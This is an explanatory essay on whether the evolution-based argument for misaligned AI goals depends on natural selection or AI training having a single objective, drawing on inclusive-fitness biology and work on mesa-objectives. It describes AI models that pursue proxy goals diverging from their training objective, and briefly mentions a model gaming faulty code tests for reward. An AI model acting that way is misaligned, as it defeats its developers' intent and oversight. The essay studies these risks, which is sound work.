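# Does the natural selection argument for misaligned AI goals need a single training objective?

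## What is the natural selection argument, and what does it assume about the objective?

The natural selection argument is about what goals AI models will end up with, and it is based on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans in whatever ways spread their genes, yet hardly anyone sets out to spread genes. People want food, sex, company, children and music, and many of them use contraception. Some writers infer that AI models likewise will not aim at what their developers train them for. If they are right, picking the right thing to train for would not be enough to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

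The argument relies on the idea of an objective. Some critics object that natural selection never had a single objective for humans to miss, and that AI training often has several. Whether this objection damages the argument depends on how the argument is made, and "one objective" can mean at least four things.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection happens wherever traits vary, are inherited, and affect survival and reproduction. Maarten Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* attributes these three conditions to the biologist Richard Lewontin. When they hold, traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common, without anybody intending it.

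Counting an animal's own offspring misses part of what selection favours. In some species, ants and honeybees among them, there are workers that rarely or never reproduce, and Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, starts from the puzzle that such animals pose. The standard answer, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, is that a worker's relatives carry many of the same genes. An organism's *inclusive fitness* is its effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative:

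*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings.

Some male wild turkeys court in pairs of brothers, with one dominant and the other helping. *Turkeys as Wingmen*, from Indiana Public Media, reports a study in which males courting alone averaged less than one offspring and the dominant male of a pair averaged seven. If the help accounts for the whole difference, the helper gives up less than one offspring (*c* < 1) and his brother gains more than six (*b* > 6). For full brothers, *rb* is then more than 3, which is more than three times the cost. The rule would hold even at a relatedness of 1/6.

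Turkeys don't do this calculation. Like other animals, they act on drives that happened to raise inclusive fitness in the past. What such a drive tracks is usually called a *proxy*, meaning something that matched the objective during selection but may not match it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, use the squirrel as their example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to do so. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to get through winters long before any brain could hold such a plan.

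The human taste for sugar works the same way, with one more step. Sweetness was correlated with nutrition, and nutrition was correlated with reproduction. Then people learned to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no energy or nutritional value (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). A change like this, from the conditions of selection or training to conditions outside them, is called a *distribution shift*.

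### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start out random. Developers choose a measure of how well the network does, called a *loss* if lower is better and a *reward* if higher is better. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

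To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model with one parameter, *a*, predicts *y* = *ax*. The loss is squared error, which *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* uses to explain linear regression. The one training example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, and *a* starts at 1, so the model predicts 2, is wrong by 4, and has a loss of 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so raising *a* lowers the loss. Raising *a* by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings it to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring *a* close to 3 and the loss close to zero. Squared error determined every update, but the finished model, *y* = 3*x*, contains no formula for squared error.

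The *outer objective* is what a selection or training process scores and favours, such as fitness, loss or reward. The *learned goal* is what the resulting organism or model pursues, if it pursues anything. To *internalise* the outer objective is to come to pursue the objective itself, rather than only things that correlated with it in training.

### The argument in steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

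1. Natural selection shaped humans according to an outer objective, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans did not internalise it. Their goals are proxies for it, such as sweet food and sex.
3. When conditions changed, the proxies came apart from inclusive fitness, and humans went on pursuing the proxies.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: both select on outward results, and neither writes the outer objective into the thing it shapes.
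5. AI models will meet conditions that their training did not cover.
6. So AI models will probably not internalise their outer objective either, and under new conditions they will pursue something else.

Premises 2 and 3 rest mostly on everyday observation, and contraception is the usual example. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds that becoming able to reason about genes did not make humans eat and mate for the sake of them. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they had no concept of genes that could have given them another reason. Humans have that concept and could now act on it, but they still eat and mate for the old reasons. Soares observes that clever people want more accurate beliefs but do not want to replace their enjoyment of a meal with a calculation about reproduction.

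Yudkowsky's version from the same year, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, focuses more on timing. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In item 15, he argues that human behaviour still roughly promoted fitness for most of a 50,000-year rise in human ability, even after farming arrived. Then a lot of technology, including contraception, arrived in a quick burst, and many of the conditions that had made behaviour promote fitness failed at once. The worry for AI is that good behaviour until late in training would be weak evidence about later behaviour.

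Yudkowsky and Soares offer some further evidence for premise 2 in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another part of the supplement. Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but there was no rush to use them. They also ran an online poll about a hypothetical offer. For one dollar, a million children would be born next year, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes, and the respondent would owe them nothing. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9 percent declined. They equate the offer to about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. A parent passes on only 23 chromosomes to each child, so about 43,000 looks like the better figure, which makes the refusals more surprising. They advise against taking the poll too seriously because the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's Twitter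 followers don't represent humanity. Still, the sample would have to be very unusual to produce this result if most people were dedicated to spreading their genes.

Premise 4 compares natural selection with gradient descent and claims that they are alike in only one respect. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe both as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". They also list large differences. For instance, natural selection has to pass everything it retains through a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts each parameter of the network directly.

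Premise 4 also has support that doesn't depend on biology. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an AI agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward doesn't favor either one. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent would seek the door and the second would seek the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective a model is trained on the "base objective". If the trained model searches for ways to achieve some goal, they call that goal its "mesa-objective" (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). They call a model "pseudo-aligned"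 when the two objectives agree on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They illustrate this with humans, whose brains pursue mesa-objectives that differ from evolution's base objective.

The doors example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not how often, and the main statements of the argument differ considerably on that. Hubinger and colleagues call the evolutionary case an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", and they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Yudkowsky relies on it much more. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, he points out that it is the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence, and he gives a reason to expect the same result again: a search of limited power first finds solutions that merely behave well, and stops there. The 2025 book goes further, claiming that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely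 to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Hanson's 2025 critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*). These versions of the argument may not all depend on premise 1 in the same way.

### What the main statements call the objective

Premise 1 speaks of *an* outer objective. Most of the main statements are more emphatic than that.

Yudkowsky has described evolution as having a single objective since at least 2007, when he called inclusive genetic fitness its "sole and absolute obsession" in *Thou Art Godshatter*. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a "very exact, very simple loss function" (item 16) and writes that human ancestors were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else" (item 21). Soares (2022) writes of optimising apes for inclusive genetic fitness as if the target needed no description, and does not call it simple or exact. Hubinger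 and colleagues are the most cautious. They write that evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness "to a first approximation", and add in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the mess of human motives "makes a mockery of the single, unified objective" that selection trained human ancestors for, namely passing on genes. In a footnote to the same page, they concede that natural selection is "not a particularly simple or unified process".

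### Four senses of "single"

"Exact", "simple", "one thing and nothing else" and "unified" describe different properties. There are at least four, and the example of a dog breeder can illustrate each of them.

| Sense | An objective has this property if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formally single | one can write it as one number to raise or lower | The breeder gives every dog a mark out of 100 and breeds from the highest |
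| Constant | it favours the same traits or behaviour throughout the process | The breeder picks the fastest dogs in every generation |
| Simple | one can state it briefly as one concept | "Fastest over 400 metres", as against a forty-page breed standard |
| Undivided | its parts do not pull against each other | The breeder wants speed and a light build, as against speed and a heavy one |

An objective can have one of these properties and lack the others. If the mark out of 100 adds points for speed to points for a heavy build, it is formally single but divided. A breeder who always breeds from the winner of the local show follows a rule that can be stated in a few words, but the rule isn't constant if the judges' tastes change, because it then favours different dogs in different years. Inclusive fitness is also formally single but somewhat divided, because the helper turkey can raise the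 part that comes through his brother only by lowering the part that comes through his own chicks.

Hubinger and colleagues speak of an "objective function", which requires only that the objective be formally single. Yudkowsky's "very simple" is a stronger claim, since many things that can be written as a number would take pages to describe. His "this one thing and nothing else" most naturally means that the objective was undivided, and perhaps also constant. "Single, unified" in the supplement seems to mean both formally single and undivided.

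The footnote in the supplement probably doesn't take back what the main text asserts. The main text calls the *objective* single and unified, while the footnote denies that the *process* is, and a process can be messy even if everything it does counts towards one score. In the footnote's example, people's knowledge of nutrition sometimes overrides their taste buds. This fits the reading, because it complicates how humans turned out without giving selection a second thing to favour. The reading is harder to square with the passage just before the "single, unified" phrase, where Yudkowsky and Soares attribute human motives to "a thousand other evolutionary pressures" acting at the same time. A critic would want to know whether a thousand pressures add up to one objective in more than a formal sense, and biologists themselves dispute whether selection maximises fitness at all.

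### Two questions, not one

So far the word "single" has described natural selection. The same four senses apply to the training of AI models, where the answers may well be different. Yet discussions of the argument often don't separate the question about natural selection from the question about training.

Item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, for example, starts from humans and their "very simple" objective and ends with a warning to anyone who hopes to train an AI on a loss function "calculated using some simple concept". Both sides of the comparison have a simple objective, so it doesn't address what happens when only one side does. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes a single, unified objective for human ancestors, but says a few paragraphs earlier that gradient descent amplifies whatever performs well on "a set of behavioral metrics". Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention this difference. They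 may think it doesn't affect the inference, and they may be right, but that needs an argument.

Critics can also blur the line between evolution's objective and AI training's. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises the book's position as the claim that evolution optimised humans "purely for reproductive fitness". The essay answers that AI training is more like breeding dogs, because developers choose the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises on, and the reward models (separate networks trained to score its answers). It also says that training a model to be pleasant to talk to can conflict with training it to be good for a user in distress. These points are about AI training, and they could all be true even if evolution did optimise humans purely for reproductive fitness.

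The two questions bear on different steps of the argument. If natural selection had no single objective, premise 1 is harder to defend, because it becomes less clear what humans failed to internalise. Premise 1 is unaffected if AI training has no single objective, but two other steps become harder to defend: premise 4, which needs the two processes to be alike in the relevant respect, and the conclusion, which refers to "their outer objective" as though each model had one. Evidence about the objective of one process therefore doesn't show whether the other has a single objective.

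## Does natural selection or AI training have a single objective?

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximises fitness. Ecologists who study animal behaviour often assume that it does, and predict how an animal will forage or mate by asking what would maximise its fitness. Population geneticists, who model how gene frequencies change over time, mostly doubt that theory can justify the assumption. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviews the dispute and largely sides with the geneticists.

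Premise 1 of the natural selection argument depends on this dispute. Fitness is formally single because it is a number, but that is a weak requirement. A horse's weight is also a number, and nobody thinks it is selection's objective. Yudkowsky's phrase "loss function" suggests something stronger. Gradient descent on a fixed set of examples lowers the loss at almost every step if the steps are small. For the comparison to hold, selection would have to raise fitness about as reliably.

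### What would count as maximising fitness

Birch sorts the possible claims by asking whose fitness they concern, and whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably drives a population towards higher mean fitness |
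| Fitness of each organism | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible trait that maximises its own fitness | Selection reliably drives a population towards the point where every organism has that trait |

An equilibrium is a point where gene frequencies stop changing. A feasible trait is one that the species could evolve, so rabbits can pass the test without having wings. The claims are logically separate, because a population's fitness might rise steadily and still level off below a peak.

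In biology, the closest thing to a falling loss is rising mean fitness. Selection can easily push mean fitness the other way.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

Fruiting bushes cover a hillside, and a bush with a trunk, in effect a tree, appears among them. Growing a trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, but the tree shades its neighbours and takes their water. Suppose a bush leaves 3 offspring among bushes and 1 among trees, while a tree leaves 4 among bushes and 2 among trees. With a mixture of neighbours, the numbers fall in between.

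| Share of trees | Offspring per bush | Offspring per tree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Almost all | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A tree always leaves one more offspring than a bush, so trees take over. As they do, the mean number of offspring falls from 3 to 2. Selection alone causes this fall, without a drought or a run of harmful mutations, by favouring the fitter type in every generation.

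Biologists call this *frequency dependence*, because how well a trait does depends on how common it is. According to Birch, more than fifty years of modeling has shown that mean fitness doesn't reliably rise under frequency dependence and rarely ends up at a maximum.

The hillside of trees is also stable. A lone bush there would leave 1 offspring while each tree leaves 2, so bushes can't return. Each tree therefore does as well as it can, given what its neighbours are doing, even though all of them would do better if the hillside were all bushes. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. The example shows that a stable population need not have the highest possible mean fitness, but it is consistent with the claim that each organism in a stable population maximises its own fitness. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends understanding fitness maximisation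 in this way, with a trait counting as stable if no rare alternative would spread better in a population where everyone has the trait.

Natural selection can lower the average number of offspring even while it raises average inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) derives the conditions under which a selfish gene spreads while the average number of offspring falls. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a gene gives its carrier 10 percent more offspring, that the carrier's neighbours lose 30 percent between them, and that relatedness between neighbours is 0.1. Hamilton's rule multiplies the neighbours' loss by relatedness, which leaves a net gain of 10 − 3 = 7 percent, so the gene spreads. Once everyone carries it, everyone gains 10 percent and loses 30, so the population has 20 percent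 fewer offspring than before. By Hamilton's accounting, however, average inclusive fitness has risen by 7 percent.

Frequency dependence can also make selection cyclical. Some bacteria produce both a toxin and its antidote. When these bacteria are rare, the toxin kills their competitors and they spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it. Without the toxin, the antidote is also wasteful, and selection favours losing it too. The population is then defenceless, and toxin producers can spread again. Birch compares such cycles to rock, paper, scissors, because each strain beats its immediate rival but none comes any closer to an optimum. What selection favours can therefore change even when nothing outside the population does.

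### Genes in combination

Mean fitness can fall even without frequency dependence. It reliably rises in simple models where fitness depends on a single gene, mating is random, selection acts only on survival, and a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes at different places (*loci*) in the genome, in which mean fitness fell over time and the population settled far from any fitness peak. Birch reports that Moran concluded the whole picture of populations climbing a fitness landscape was mistaken, and that later work by Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin reinforced the result.

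Sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness by breaking up combinations of genes that work well together. Suppose an organism has one copy of each gene, with one gene setting the size of the beak and another the strength of the jaw. Animals with large beaks and strong jaws leave 2 offspring, as do those with small beaks and weak jaws, while mismatched animals leave 1. If half the population is large and strong and the other half small and weak, mean fitness is 2. With random mating, half of all pairs combine the two types. If the genes pass on independently, half the young of those mixed pairs are mismatched, which is a quarter of the next generation. Mean fitness drops to 1.75. This example is simpler than Moran's model, but it shows the mechanism. Selection acts on how well a gene's present carriers do, and the same gene may do badly when it is combined with different genes in their offspring.

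The claim about individual organisms faces a problem even when only one gene is involved. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against the disease. People with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. Having exactly one copy is best, but a population can't stay in a state where everyone has one. Birch works through a case of this type in which everyone starts with one copy of each version of a gene. Under random mating, only half of the next generation has one of each, while a quarter has two copies of one version and a quarter has two copies of the other. The population then settles into a stable mixture in which many individuals don't have the fittest trait.

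Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, has argued that such mixtures are only temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that may halt several times, because of the details of its genetics, before it reaches its final stop, where organisms have the fittest feasible trait. For example, a new mutation might one day protect against malaria without causing anaemia. Birch accepts that this can happen, but only if the right mutations arise and the environment keeps favouring the same thing long enough for them to spread. So on Hammerstein's picture, selection maximises fitness only where it is also fairly constant.

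These cases don't count equally against the comparison with a loss function. Gradient descent can also get stuck short of the lowest possible loss, and we still say it has an objective. Sickle-cell anaemia seems to be a similar case. The trees are harder to explain away, because the population moves steadily in the wrong direction even though nothing blocks it. A defender of premise 1 can answer that selection was always increasing the share of trees. But then the objective is success relative to rivals, not the total number of surviving young.

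### Two attempts to rescue maximisation

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. On the most natural reading, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly how much organisms differ in fitness because of the separate effects of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to rule out what happened on the hillside.

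In 1972 George Price proposed a reading on which the theorem is true without exception, because it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. It gives the change that would occur if each gene kept the average effect on fitness that it has now. For a population with separate generations,

partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

When half the plants on the hillside are trees, bushes leave 2 offspring and trees leave 3. The mean is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the partial change is 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1. In the next generation, trees make up 60 percent of the plants. If bushes and trees still left 2 and 3 offspring, the mean would now be 2.6, an increase of 0.1, as the theorem requires. But the extra trees cast extra shade, which reduces each plant's offspring by 0.2, so the actual mean is 2.4.

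Some biologists attribute the gain of 0.1 to selection and the loss of 0.2 to a change in the environment. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) uses Fisher's theorem to explain what adaptations are for, and extends the account to social behaviour through inclusive fitness. Birch objects to dividing the change this way, because selection produced the extra trees and therefore their shade as well. Perhaps selection would raise mean fitness if it left the environment alone, but in cases like this selection necessarily changes the environment.

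The partial change does have a counterpart in AI training. Gradient descent also computes each step from the effect that changing the parameters would have if everything else stayed the same. Unlike on the hillside, everything else does stay the same in ordinary training on a fixed set of examples.

The biologist Alan Grafen has made a more ambitious attempt, called Formal Darwinism. He wanted to prove, from equations for gene frequencies, that organisms act as if they were maximising their fitness. In 2002 he proved four links between what selection does and what organisms do, which Birch sets out and which come to roughly this:

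1. If every organism does the best feasible thing, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no feasible alternative would spread.
2. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there are no differences for selection to act on, but some feasible alternative would spread if it appeared.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, each gene changes in frequency according to how closely it goes with fitness.
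4. If there are no differences for selection to act on and no feasible alternative would spread, every organism is doing the best feasible thing.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that each parental gene has a fair chance of reaching the offspring, that all organisms face the same problem, and that fitness doesn't depend on how common a trait is. Grafen's first version also left out social behaviour. In 2006 he extended the links to cover it by replacing an organism's own offspring with its inclusive fitness. Lehmann and Rousset argue that this extension covers only cases where the effect of one animal's act doesn't depend on what others do, which rules out most real interactions.

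Grafen's programme still deserves credit for replacing a loose way of talking with stated assumptions and proofs, and for giving a reason to pick inclusive fitness over an animal's own offspring count. Birch agrees that inclusive fitness is the better candidate of the two for a universal goal of animal behaviour, if any quantity can play that role. Grafen thinks the links support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

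Birch thinks this goes too far, because the links don't show which populations are stable. A population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene meets both conditions in link 4, because everyone is equally fit and no alternative would do better. But that population doesn't last beyond a generation. The stable mixture that follows has large, persistent differences in fitness. So evolution doesn't settle in the state that Grafen's links describe.

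Birch concludes that theory alone can't show that selection always maximises fitness, and he suggests looking for the conditions under which it does. If an eye or a wing comes close to the best feasible design, those conditions probably held while it evolved. So the claim in premise 1 that selection maximised fitness in human ancestors is a hypothesis about particular human traits, and it needs its own evidence.

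### What do individual animals appear to maximise?

The natural selection argument is about the goals of individuals, so it matters whether selection favours individuals that act as if they had one particular goal. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) tested this with a mathematical model in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*. The model's population is divided among a very large number of patches, each with the same number of adults. The adults in a patch interact in games with any number of moves, and the results affect how many offspring they have. Some offspring stay and others move to another patch, where they compete for a place. Lehmann and colleagues then looked at populations that no mutant could invade and asked whether the individuals in them behaved as if each were maximising some goal.

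"Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?" finds that "no simple and general individual-centered goal function emerges" in a population where individuals tend to live near their relatives. The quantity at its maximum in such a population is a gene's *invasion fitness*, the rate at which the gene spreads when it is rare. That rate depends on whom the gene's carriers meet over many generations. Because carriers tend to live near their relatives, whom they meet depends in turn on how well the gene has been doing. No individual controls any of this, and in general invasion fitness can't be translated into a fixed goal for an individual to pursue.

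An important exception is weak selection, where competing versions of a gene differ only slightly in their effects. In that case, individuals do behave as if they were maximising one quantity, a weighted sum of the individual's own gain, the gain to the group if everyone behaved the same way, and the individual's lead over its neighbours. This is formally a single goal, but its parts can conflict. For example, sharing food may be good for the group if everyone does it, but make an animal lose its lead over the neighbours it shares with.

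Defenders of inclusive fitness mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its importance. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) say it is uncontested that other quantities predict gene frequencies in a wider range of models, but they argue that research on social behaviour would be more or less impossible without inclusive fitness. *What’s wrong with evolutionary biology?* reports a similar defence, that the theory succeeds because it isolates the component of evolutionary change that tends towards an optimum.

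Lehmann later came to agree partly with the defenders. In *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, Lehmann and Rousset (2020) show that under weak selection, in a population close to a stable state, each individual appears to maximise its inclusive fitness. They describe this as a first-order approximation and compare it to Newtonian mechanics, which is not exactly true but was accurate enough to land people on the moon. Under strong selection, the result doesn't hold in general.

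Lutz Fromhage and colleagues argued that biologists should replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help that an animal receives from others. They worried that the standard measure leaves out too much. A termite queen can't reproduce without her workers, so removing every offspring that depended on help would give her a score of zero. In the newest reply, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (November 2026), Wild and West answer that this misreads the standard measure, which removes only the help that differs from the population average.

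They also argue that the proposed replacement counts some offspring twice. Suppose a gene makes animals give up 2 offspring each so that their full siblings can have 3 more. The folk measure credits an animal with 1.5 offspring for the help it gives and another 1.5 for the help it gets from its siblings, who often carry the gene too. The total is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1, which suggests the gene will spread. Hamilton's rule gives ½ × 3 − 2 = −½, which means the gene will die out, and population genetics confirms this. Fromhage and co-author Michael Jennions acknowledge the problem and propose a correction, but Wild and West don't think it works.

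Wild and West state that one can say selection maximises a quantity only if an organism controls that quantity and selection favours genes that increase it. Yet they describe the idea that organisms seem designed to maximise fitness as "an incredibly useful approximation".

The approximation may be good for human ancestors. Birch (2017) notes in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that Hamilton thought weak selection built complex adaptations step by step, and the human brain is presumably one of these. So it is reasonable to say that selection shaped human brains roughly as if to maximise inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky's "very exact" is harder to defend, since the biologists defend an approximation that holds under certain conditions.

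### Conflict inside the genome

So far, "the organism's fitness" has had a single meaning. But the genes in one body sometimes spread in different ways, and then what helps one gene harms the rest.

An animal with two parents has two copies of most genes and passes one of them to each of its offspring. A given copy therefore normally reaches half of the offspring. Now suppose that a rare gene manages to reach 90 percent of them, but that its carriers have a fifth fewer offspring. For every offspring that a normal animal would have had, a carrier has 0.8, and 90 percent of those inherit the gene:

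0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

An ordinary gene in a normal animal has a score of 0.5, so the rare gene spreads even though it harms the animal that carries it. While rare, it would still spread if it cut the animal's number of offspring by 40 percent, because its score would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

This is a loss for the carrier's other genes. An ordinary gene elsewhere in the same body still reaches half of the offspring, but there are fewer of them, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Selection then favours any gene that restores fair inheritance, counteracting the gene that distorts it. Biologists call this distortion *meiotic drive*, after meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. Grafen's proofs have to assume that it doesn't occur.

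This matters for the definition of inclusive fitness as an organism's effect on the spread of its genes. When inheritance is fair, whatever spreads one of an animal's genes through its offspring spreads the others equally well, on average. That is no longer true in a carrier of the rare gene, so the definition doesn't give a single answer. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that one can speak of maximisation in complete generality only at the level of the gene. A simple description still holds at that level, which is that genes that make more copies of themselves become more common. But each gene then has its own score, and the scores can conflict, so this simple description doesn't provide a single objective.

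Inheritance is normally fair, so this kind of conflict doesn't make inclusive fitness useless. But it does count against Yudkowsky's statement that selection optimised human ancestors around "this one thing and nothing else", if he meant the fitness of whole organisms.

### Is fitness the target of selection or a measure of it?

Some critics of the natural selection argument make the more basic objection that selection may not select for fitness, even where it raises fitness.

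Suppose a breeder has 100 peppered moths and prefers pale ones. In this simplified example, one gene controls colour. The gene has a pale version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Of the 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 pale copies in the original population become 5,400, and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The fitness of each version is the number of copies that each original copy leaves on average, which is 45 for pale and 32.5 for dark.

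The breeder is breeding for paleness, and the figures 45 and 32.5 show how strongly. The mean fitness of the moths goes up as the pale version becomes more common, but it would be odd to say the breeder is breeding for fitness. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Whatever someone selects for will have high fitness by definition.

The arithmetic is the same if the breeder is replaced by birds that eat the moths they can see, so the critics argue that selection in the wild also targets particular traits, and that those traits change. Pale moths were once the usual kind in England because they were hard to see on pale surfaces. When factories covered some cities in soot, dark moths became more common, and when the air became cleaner, the pale ones returned. On this view, selection targeted one color and then another, and "fitness" is just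 a name for the strength of selection on whichever trait was favored at the time.

One reply is that the breeder chose a colour first and then arranged for moths of that colour to have more offspring, whereas nobody chose a colour for the wild moths. Some of them survived because birds overlooked them, and their colour spread as a result. If the trees had turned green, green moths would have had the advantage. We could have predicted this from knowing that selection favours whatever helps moths survive and reproduce, but not from a list of the colours it favoured in the past. That is a good reason to regard survival and reproduction as the objective, and colour as a means to it.

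Another reply is that one can restate a series of changing targets as a single rule. When a species moves from a cold region to a warm one, one can equally describe selection as switching from long fur to short fur or as favouring "if cold, long fur; otherwise, short fur" the whole time. Some animals do follow such a rule, growing a thicker coat for the winter, so this is more than a verbal trick. A similar rule for the bacteria would be "make the toxin if your neighbours have no antidote". With enough conditions, one could in principle write out inclusive fitness as one enormous rule that covers every environment.

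The rewritten objective is constant but no longer simple, because a rule that lists the best trait for every possible environment would be far too long to write down. We can make it short again only by replacing the list with "whatever spreads the organism's genes". So whether natural selection had a constant objective depends partly on whether we describe it in terms of fitness or traits.

The rewriting also hides the fact that selection tests only the parts of the rule that apply in current conditions. A species that lives in the cold for long enough will tend to lose its adaptations to heat, because mutations damage them and selection doesn't remove those mutations. The full rule may describe what selection would favour in any environment, but a species' inherited traits depend on the environments its ancestors lived in. In that respect the critics are right to look at specific traits,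 even if fitness is the better description of what selection favours.

### The objectives of AI training

Developers usually train a current language model in several stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training strengthens the parts of the network that led to high-scoring attempts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI models pursue, emphasises that developers then test the model with evaluations they kept out of training, and if they don't like the results, they change the training and try again, or decide not to release the model. They may also try to correct its behaviour with a final round of training on carefully chosen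 examples.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning each have a formally single objective, because each update to the model comes from a single number. The process as a whole has no such number, since nobody combines the prediction error from pretraining, the reward from reinforcement learning and the developers' opinion of the finished model into one score.

Even a single reward can be divided into parts. In the essay's example, an AI agent writes code, and its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose the agent can give either of two answers, and both parts of the reward are on a scale from 0 to 1.

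| | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total, equal weights | Total, tests count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If a test and the reward model's score have equal weight, training favours answer B, which fails some of the tests but scores better with the reward model. If a test counts twice as much as the score, training favours answer A. The two answers tie when a test counts one and a half times as much. So the objective isn't fully specified until somebody chooses the weights.

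Inclusive fitness also adds up different things, such as an animal's own offspring and its brother's, but the relatedness between the two animals determines how much the brother's offspring count. A developer has no comparable rule for deciding how much a passed test should count.

The parts of an AI model's training can conflict in other ways too. If some of the tests used to grade its code contain mistakes, a model can earn more reward by writing code that passes the faulty tests than by writing correct code. The developers' own checks often discourage this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that when a model earns high reward through bad behaviour, the developers may later notice the behaviour and retrain the model.

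The objective is more constant in pretraining than in natural selection, because the text stays the same however well the model predicts it. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to the shade that trees cast on each other. Reinforcement learning can be more like natural selection. When a Go-playing program trains against copies of itself, a trick that beats weak opponents may win many games early on but none once the copies learn to defend against it. The moves that training favours change, even though the objective is always to win. This is a milder change than in the bacteria, where selection first favours making the toxin and then favours not making it, as if the program began to be rewarded for losing.

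A developer can also use different rewards for different tasks within one training run, such as tests for code and a reward model for conversation. One can describe these as separate objectives or, as with the fur, as one conditional rule: "if the task is code, pass the tests; if it is conversation, get a high score from the reward model". This rule is constant in the same sense as the rule about fur, and each part likewise affects the model only on the tasks where it applies.

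Only some of these objectives are simple. "Predict the next piece of text" and "win at Go" each take a few words to state. Developers can also say briefly what they want a reward model to do, such as give high scores to answers that people would find helpful. But training favours whatever the reward model actually scores highly, which may have no short description.

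## Which versions of the argument need a single objective?

Natural selection had a single objective only approximately, and developers train current language models on several. How much this damages the natural selection argument depends on what one wants to infer from the human case. People who use the argument infer at least four different things, often without saying which:

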